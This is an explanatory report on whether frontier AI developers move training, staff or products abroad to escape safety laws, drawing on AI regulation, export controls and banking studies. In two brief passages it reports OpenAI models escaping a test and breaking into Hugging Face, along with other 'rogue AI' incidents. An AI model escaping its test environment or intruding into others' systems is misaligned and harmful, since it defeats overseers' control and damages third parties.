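# Will frontier AI development relocate to escape safety regulation, and what prevents it?

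## What would it mean for frontier AI development to move?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed safety regulation for these companies, meaning binding rules that aim to reduce severe harm from AI models, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Companies and some officials warn that strict rules will push the most advanced development to places with laxer ones. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as development, because it combines several ingredients and some can move much more easily than others.

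### What goes into a frontier model

Researchers and engineers design a model and run the experiments that lead up to it. They need data (text, code, images, records of human feedback) and compute, the processing power of AI chips in data centres. A large data centre draws as much electricity as a city. All of this often costs billions of dollars before a model earns anything.

A training run combines these ingredients. Over weeks or months, software adjusts a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Lawmakers commonly measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations. California's threshold is 10^26, which 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach in about 29 days. The run produces a file of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, that file takes up two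 terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Running a model for customers is a separate process from training it. The developer loads copies of the trained model's weights onto chips in many data centres and uses them to answer customers' requests. Someone in Paris can therefore use a model trained in Texas, and the developer can stop serving Paris without changing anything in Texas.

### Six things that can move

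Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity across jurisdictions so that a lighter rule applies to it. Shipping is an old example. The country where a ship is registered supplies the law for much of what happens on board, so an owner with an office in Athens can register a ship in Liberia to bring it under Liberian law, without moving the office or changing customers or routes.

An AI developer has more such facts to play with, and "moving" can refer to any of the following.

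- *The legal seat.* Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the carmaker's incorporation from Delaware to Texas. That took a vote and some filings, and no factory went anywhere.
- *A training run.* A developer in San Francisco could rent chips in Norway for three months, send its code and data over the network, and copy the weights home at the end. Its researchers would never leave their desks.
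- *The next data centre.* Nobody puts a finished data centre on a ship, but a growing company keeps choosing where to build another. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large campus in Abu Dhabi while construction went on in Texas.
- *The staff.* A company could open a laboratory in Zurich and offer its research team a transfer. Each researcher would then decide separately, with a family and a visa to think about.
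- *The product.* OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to it. Development in California carried on.
- *The technical lead.* Foreign rivals could overtake regulated companies that stay exactly where they are. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* raises this worry about California and New York, whose lawmakers it contrasts with a White House that puts beating China first.

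The last item is displacement rather than relocation, and it requires different evidence because a count of companies that left would miss it. The others can also happen separately. A company might move its legal seat but keep all its chips at home, or build abroad for cheap electricity rather than to escape regulation. And moving helps a company avoid a law only if it changes the fact that determines whether the law applies, which may be where the company develops its models, where it operates or where it sells.

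### What the laws require at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts general-purpose models by training compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two tiers. Providers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office designates as systemic risks, must also evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

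The Act words those four duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice that companies may choose to sign. Signatories agree to let outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model closely resembles one that already counts as safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. The European list of harms is also longer than any American one. It includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, while the American state laws cover only catastrophes.

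California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Without the affiliates clause, a company could split itself in two to get under the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies in scope at five to eight.

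The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and about every three months send the state's Office of Emergency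 Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a danger.

No official approves the framework, and the statute doesn't let the state forbid a training run or a release. A developer that fails to apply a safeguard faces a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, only if it promised that safeguard in its framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

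New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with amendments. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the amendments as bringing the act closer to California's law. CSIS reports that the final text uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. The main practical difference is that New York requires faster incident reporting, in most cases within 72 hours.

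Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which goes further. It is the first law in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

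| | Outside check | Incident reports due | Top penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Optional; developer discloses any use | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
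| New York RAISE Act | Optional; developer discloses any use | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

Compute thresholds strongly affect how many models each law covers. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more that exceeded only the lower European one. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the true figures are probably higher, but the European rules clearly cover more models. A fixed threshold also gives companies a way to avoid regulation without relocating, and Brookings notes the worry that they will train just below 10^26 operations. The Center for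 Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. California's SB 53 addresses this by having a state department review the definitions every year from 2027.

Washington has tried to override the state laws but has not yet succeeded. An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but finds that it did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In Congress, a bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed suspending state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of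 state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. Passing the FRONTIER Act would be more like extending the Illinois law nationwide than like deregulation.

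### From disclosure to limits on training

The three state laws are near the mild end of what governments could demand. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support SB 53 for a similar reason. They argue that governments do not yet know which safeguards work and that disclosure produces the evidence, and they expect stronger rules to follow.

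Independent audits are more demanding, though how much more depends on what the auditor checks. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so the company still sets the standard but no longer judges its own compliance. Even this has met resistance. According to CSIS, a mandatory outside check was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed from the final text, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

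Licensing would require a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. The idea came back in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to prove future models safe before releasing them. The order that came out in June made pre-release safety testing voluntary.

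Some proposals would let the authorities block a particular model. New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed follows the Californian pattern instead. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, placed duties on the operators of computing clusters, and allowed the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome, which complicates the view of Europe as strict and America as a refuge from regulation.

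California has since begun to tighten its rules again. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. OpenAI had already asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company had once opposed the law and changed course after its own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because OpenAI had its reputation to repair, the request is weak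 evidence of what it would tolerate in calmer times, but it is still some evidence against the claim that disclosure duties drive developers away.

The strictest regulations would limit training itself, such as through a ceiling on compute or a pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the jurisdictions compared here has adopted such a limit.

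The reason to move is quite different at the two ends of this range. A developer that escaped SB 53 would avoid some paperwork, some staff time and the risk of a modest fine, but it could train the same model if it stayed. Under a ceiling on compute, a developer that stays cannot build its next model, however much it spends on compliance, while a rival beyond the ceiling's reach can. Rules about release fall between the two, and may lead a company to withdraw its product from one market without moving any researchers or chips.

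## Have AI developers moved to escape rules so far?

AI companies have warned about leaving far more often than they have left. The best-known warning came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in London in May 2023, while the European Parliament was amending the AI Act. He worried that the draft would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk systems. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the Act, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his warning, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

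OpenAI went on to expand in Europe. It announced a Dublin office in September 2023, later opened a research office in Zurich, and signed the EU AI Act's Code of Practice in 2025. Even if Altman had meant his threat to leave the EU, carrying it out would have cut Europeans off from ChatGPT without relocating OpenAI's research, which was done in San Francisco.

A threat to leave can affect a law even if nobody carries it out. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and the text that the European Parliament adopted that month did not treat them that way. But the lobbying dated from 2022, before Altman's remark, so the remark may have added little to it.

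### The exodus that California was told to expect

The next round of warnings concerned SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The news site CalMatters collected the objections in August 2024. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta wrote that it would deter innovation in the state. More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator argued in a letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Although they all predicted that the bill would discourage AI work in California, none of them promised to leave.

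OpenAI came closer. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, it predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving its headquarters would not have exempted OpenAI. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, offered to support the bill if lawmakers made changes, such as dropping a proposed state agency that would have reviewed developers' certifications.

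Wiener also reminded the industry of California's 2018 privacy law. He said its opponents had "told us that everyone was going to leave California if we passed it", and that didn't happen. He was defending his own bill, and a privacy law burdens companies differently from a law about dangerous models. Still, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in California in the eight years since the privacy law passed. SB 1047 was vetoed, so we can't know what effect it would have had.

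SB 53 is a better test, because Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it has applied since January 2026. No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or a laboratory because of it or any other AI safety law. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, announced in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, but he blamed a state law about schools and gender identity, and a month later he supported SB 1047. The startup Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but not to avoid a safety law. Austria has invited Anthropic to come to the country.

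Companies that disliked state laws turned to politics rather than moving. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group launched with more than $100 million to oppose what it saw as a patchwork of state rules. Lobbying for a federal law that overrides California's costs much less than moving a research laboratory, and if it works, it removes the rule for everyone.

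The lack of exits so far is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter laws. SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year and costs a large developer little, so a company had almost nothing to gain by leaving. A count of departures would also miss a company that quietly opened its next laboratory in another state.

### Two companies that asked for more

By late October 2026, two of the companies that SB 53 covers had asked California to strengthen it. OpenAI did so in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin says the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure duties and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and to impose cybersecurity duties at every stage of development. But it defines a serious incident narrowly, as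 one involving a model that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly closely but excludes many other kinds of incident.

Anthropic's proposal is much stronger. In a letter to Newsom dated October 15, the company proposed that independent evaluators report risks to the state's attorney general (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could order a developer to pause a model's release, its internal use, or further work on it. Outside auditors would work inside the leading companies, which would pay into a state-run fund so that no auditor depended on the company it was auditing. Large developers would publish risk reports at least every six months.

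OpenAI sent Newsom its own recommendations five days later. It backed shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies but not court orders to block models.

Neither letter proves that the company that wrote it would stay if California adopted the proposals. Asking for a law commits a company to little, and a rule that binds every competitor hurts each of them less than a promise that only one company makes. But Anthropic, which has its headquarters in California, asked for a power that could halt its own development work. That would be an odd request from a company that planned to leave if it were granted. OpenAI accepts inspection and shutdown controls but does not mention court orders. This omission may be the more useful clue that resistance begins when the state could block a model.

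### Products that Europe got late

Companies have several times withheld products from the EU, which is much easier than moving a laboratory. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google had not yet given it enough information about how Bard protected privacy. Google released Bard in the EU in July, with additional privacy controls.

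Meta went further with Llama, its family of downloadable models. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was European privacy law, which limits training on users' data, and not the AI Act. When the models came out in September, their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use the text-only versions.

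Apple, though not a frontier developer, is a similar case. In June 2024 it postponed a set of iPhone AI features in the EU, saying that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, might compromise users' security. Apple released the features there the following spring.

The companies cited privacy law twice and competition law once. The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models could hardly have been the reason, because they did not apply until August 2025. Apple and Meta were also in dispute with European regulators at the time and had reason to make the rules look burdensome. Even if their explanations are taken at face value, the companies gave up European users or delayed serving them, while research and training continued elsewhere as before.

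### How Chinese companies came to train in Malaysia

The clearest case of training that did move comes from China, in response to American export controls. These controls require a government licence before certain goods leave the United States or reach certain foreigners, and since October 2022 the US government has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Nvidia, the main designer of those chips, made a weaker one for the Chinese market, the H20, but the Trump administration restricted that too in April 2025.

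Training abroad then increased steadily, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times in November 2025. Two people with direct knowledge said Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were among the companies training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models ranked among the best in the world.

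A non-Chinese company builds a data centre, for example in the Malaysian state of Johor, buys Nvidia chips for it and keeps ownership of them. A Chinese developer signs a lease, and its engineers run the training remotely and copy the finished weights to China, but the chips never enter the country.

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a smaller case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers and planned to bring the resulting model back. Their employer had first rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When sellers began to check their customers more closely, it registered a Malaysian company with local directors.

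American law allowed this because it regulated the shipment of chips, not their remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 official opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In it, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules. It confirmed this in 2014, when cloud computing mostly meant websites and storage. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Remote use therefore remained allowed, and a data centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that "it's all legally compliant".

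The largest known plan is ByteDance's. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* summarises a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, on about 500 computing systems in Malaysia with a total of around 36,000 B200 chips. The US government does not allow Nvidia to sell any chips of that generation to China. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani had existed only since late 2023, had a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and had been renting servers with older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani said its customers did not own the chips or have any claim on them. ByteDance planned to use the cluster for research outside China and to serve its customers abroad, so not all of it would be for training.

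Chinese developers have not moved all their training abroad to get chips. China does not let its technology companies send private data out of the country, so training a model on a Chinese client's data has to happen in China, according to The Irish Times. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the controls took effect. According to The Decoder, the news site The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek was also using thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

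Chinese developers moved training abroad quickly. The H20 restriction came in April, and by November people in the industry were describing a steady shift. The developers could do this because other companies had already built data centres abroad and filled them with chips, and because the trained weights are easy to copy home. Moving a training run would be no harder technically for an American or European developer.

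The companies' motive for training abroad is harder to generalize to safety regulation. The export controls took away the best chips rather than adding the expense of tests and reports, so a company that trained only in China had to accept weaker hardware. That is much more like a ceiling on compute than like SB 53, and it is weak evidence about whether a developer would go abroad to avoid a safety framework and a few incident reports. The companies also kept their headquarters and most of their staff in China. ByteDance does have sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, which do not clearly predate its difficulties with chips but may exist for ordinary commercial reasons. And the rule the companies avoided came from a foreign government, so they did not have to defy their own.

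### How the United States closed the route

On November 19, 2026, the United States extended its controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text of the rule itself, which gives the training of advanced models as the target.

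The law restricts the supply of chips but does not forbid Chinese companies to rent computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips within a country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. The rule applies worldwide and also covers later changes of use. For example, a data centre in Johor that bought its chips to serve a Japanese bank cannot later use them for a large Chinese customer without a licence.

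These customers are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The test therefore covers the subsidiaries in the Wall Street Journal's story. A Malaysian company with Malaysian directors still counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. That status would change only if the parent moved, regardless of where the chips, the contract or the subsidiary went.

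"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. The measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that, for an earlier rule, the White House estimated that 26.9 million TPP was equivalent to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which also comes to about 15,800 TPP per chip.

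A cluster of 760 H100s is very small for a frontier developer. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so ByteDance's planned cluster would exceed the American limit about 108 times over and could reach California's threshold in roughly five weeks. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026) judges that the American limit covers almost any AI data centre.

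A developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of fifty places. The rule therefore adds up the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single whole, even if only a network connects them. Fifty sites working on one training run would seem to fit that definition. Morrison Foerster sees how the total is calculated as a key point for industry to raise during the public comment period, which closes in January 2027.

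Another part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because the US government sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The remote-access rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

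Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that depends on buying Nvidia's next chip. The rule also contains claims about the legal status of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable, so the operators' confidence in 2025 that those rentals were legal may still be challenged.

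### The first weeks

Host governments complied quickly. The day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had a lot to lose whether or not it complied. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. But the US government has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions.

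On November 24 the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. It suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the six related companies, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Malaysia told its data centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

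In China, the effects so far are mostly changes of plan. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI has missed its November date for a new flagship model because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The rule could delay that release further, into 2027.

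The largest companies are turning to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, and may now move up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. They also may not be able to buy as many Chinese chips as they want, because Chinese factories cannot meet the demand and the same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

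These reports rely largely on unnamed sources and cover barely two weeks, so they are better evidence of what the companies fear than of the rule's effects. The cost of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, also fell slightly, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, a drop of 7%. One former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never appear, while a property consultant in Johor said that investors had become more selective but had not left.

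Asian data centres still need customers for the chips they have already installed, and *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are now looking in the United States. The new rule does not limit how much computing power an American developer may rent in Johor.

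## What did banks move when their rules tightened?

Economists know much more about how banks respond to regulation than about how AI developers do, because banks report their lending to supervisors and countries have changed their banking rules many times. Many of these rules concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. If a borrower defaults, the owners lose money first, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses.

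The Basel accords, a series of international agreements, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. At that level a bank needs £8 of capital to make an ordinary £100 loan. If the supervisor raises the minimum to 10%, the bank must either lend less or raise another £2 from its owners, which usually costs more than borrowing. It may also try to make the loan where the old minimum still applies.

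### Money that crossed borders

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They scored each country's rules using three worldwide surveys of regulators, then compared the scores with the yearly growth of banks' foreign claims (loans, securities and other assets), allowing for differences in wealth, population, distance, language and legal systems.

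Money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. Banks' foreign claims grew by 2.9% in an average year. Other things being equal, they grew 2.25 percentage points faster in the country that restricted banks' activities least than in the country that restricted them most. They also grew about one percentage point faster when the bank's home country had capital rules that were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries. The data count each loan under the country where the bank has its headquarters, so they reflect money moving while head offices stayed where they were.

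Lenient rules were not enough to attract much money, however. When Houston and colleagues looked only at where the money went, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with about 6 points of extra growth, compared with 2.6 points for the entire gap between the most and least restrictive countries. Differences in regulation also mattered more when the receiving country was rich and protected property well. Banks may like lenient supervision, but they also want courts that will enforce repayment.

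Showing that the rules caused the flows is harder. A government might loosen its rules because foreign money is already arriving, or tighten them because it is leaving. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by using traits that help predict a country's regulations but should not affect bank flows directly, including its latitude and ethnic divisions. But latitude is also related to wealth and trade, which may affect bank flows, and they accept that reverse causality remains possible.

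Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025) cite studies that found the opposite effect, with banks that faced higher standards reducing their cross-border lending. Both results can be right, because some rules also apply to a bank's foreign lending. If a German bank must hold the same capital against a loan in Warsaw as against one in Frankfurt, it gains nothing by moving the loan, and a higher requirement may reduce its lending in both cities.

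Banks can also change the kind of lending they do abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell studied this in *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), which covers 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking system. In the Czech Republic, the three main banks belonged to Austrian, Belgian and French groups. A firm in one town might therefore depend on a bank with strict home-country rules, while a similar firm in the next town depended on a bank with looser ones. Comparing towns within a country removes the effect of that country's own rules. The study used surveys of more than 9,600 firms about whether they needed credit and could get it.

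The study measured a firm's risk by whether an outside auditor had checked its accounts. An earlier version, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011), reports that unaudited firms were 6.9% less likely to be refused credit or discouraged from applying where the local banks' home countries had tight restrictions on bank activities (the 75th percentile of strictness) than where they had loose ones (the 25th percentile). Audited firms had the same chance of credit in both places. The banks seemed to be seeking risks abroad that they could not take at home.

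Not every strict rule had this effect. Banks whose home countries protected them from competition were choosier abroad, perhaps because they had a profitable business to lose. Capital requirements mattered less than restrictions on activities. In the 2011 version, they had a statistically significant effect only among banks with weak supervision at home, and only under one of three ways of weighting the data. The survey didn't record which bank had refused which firm, so the researchers had to infer it from the branches in each town. A firm without an auditor is harder to assess, but it may still repay its loan.

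### How a third of a British cut leaked away

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from Britain. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated. The ratios averaged 10.8% and ranged from 8% to 23%, and the FSA changed individual banks' ratios 132 times. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used the FSA's confidential records to see what happened to lending after each change.

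The FSA's authority depended on a bank's legal form. A foreign bank could operate in London through a subsidiary, a separate British company that had to meet the FSA's requirement. It could instead open a branch, which was legally part of the foreign parent and followed the parent's home rules, typically a flat 8%. Two foreign banks could therefore compete for the same customer under different requirements. The sample contained 104 regulated banks and 173 branches outside the rule.

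When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, the growth of that bank's lending to businesses fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 points. The banks generally met the higher ratio by lending less rather than by raising new capital. For every 1% that the regulated banks cut their lending because of the rule, the branches serving the same industries increased theirs by about 3%.

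A 3% rise against a 1% cut may sound as though the branches more than cancelled the policy, but they were much smaller. An average regulated bank had £9.5 billion of lending and an average branch £0.63 billion, so in round numbers:

- 104 regulated banks × £9.5 billion ≈ £1,000 billion, and a 1% cut removes £10 billion.
- 173 branches × £0.63 billion ≈ £110 billion, and a 3% rise adds £3.3 billion.
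- £3.3 billion ÷ £10 billion ≈ one third.

Activity outside the rule cancelled a third of the cut in lending, leaving two thirds in place. The share of a rule's effect that is cancelled this way is called leakage.

The study is persuasive because of why the FSA changed requirements. Its reviews concentrated on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, which had little to do with lending. Aiyar and colleagues checked this and found that a bank's bad loans, past or future, didn't predict changes in its requirement. They also allowed for customers' demand for credit by tracking employment in 14 industries. The branches provide a further check. The FSA didn't set their capital, so a change in a competitor's requirement probably affected them only through the business that the competitor gave up. The study wasn't a true experiment, and Aiyar and colleagues say they can't definitively exclude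 other causes. But Houston and colleagues had to compare whole countries, which differ in many more ways than two lenders in London do.

The true leakage was probably more than a third, because British companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds, and the calculation leaves both out. Aiyar and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain seemed to shift loans from the subsidiary to the branch, and that this shift was stronger than the one between unrelated lenders. So part of the leakage was relocation within a single company, and the rest was displacement, in which rivals lent to customers that a regulated bank had turned away.

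### Lenders outside the banking rules

Business can escape a rule by moving to less regulated firms in the same country. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied American home loans after the financial crisis, when banks faced stricter capital rules, more lawsuits over mortgages and, in some cases, a new supervisor. They found that shadow banks' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. These lenders do not take insured deposits, so they escape much of the regulation that applies to banks.

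The new burdens fell more heavily on banks in some areas than in others. Buchak and colleagues compared changes in lending between these areas, which helps separate the effect of regulation from national changes in the mortgage market. Banks pulled back from lending most in the areas where the rules constrained them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

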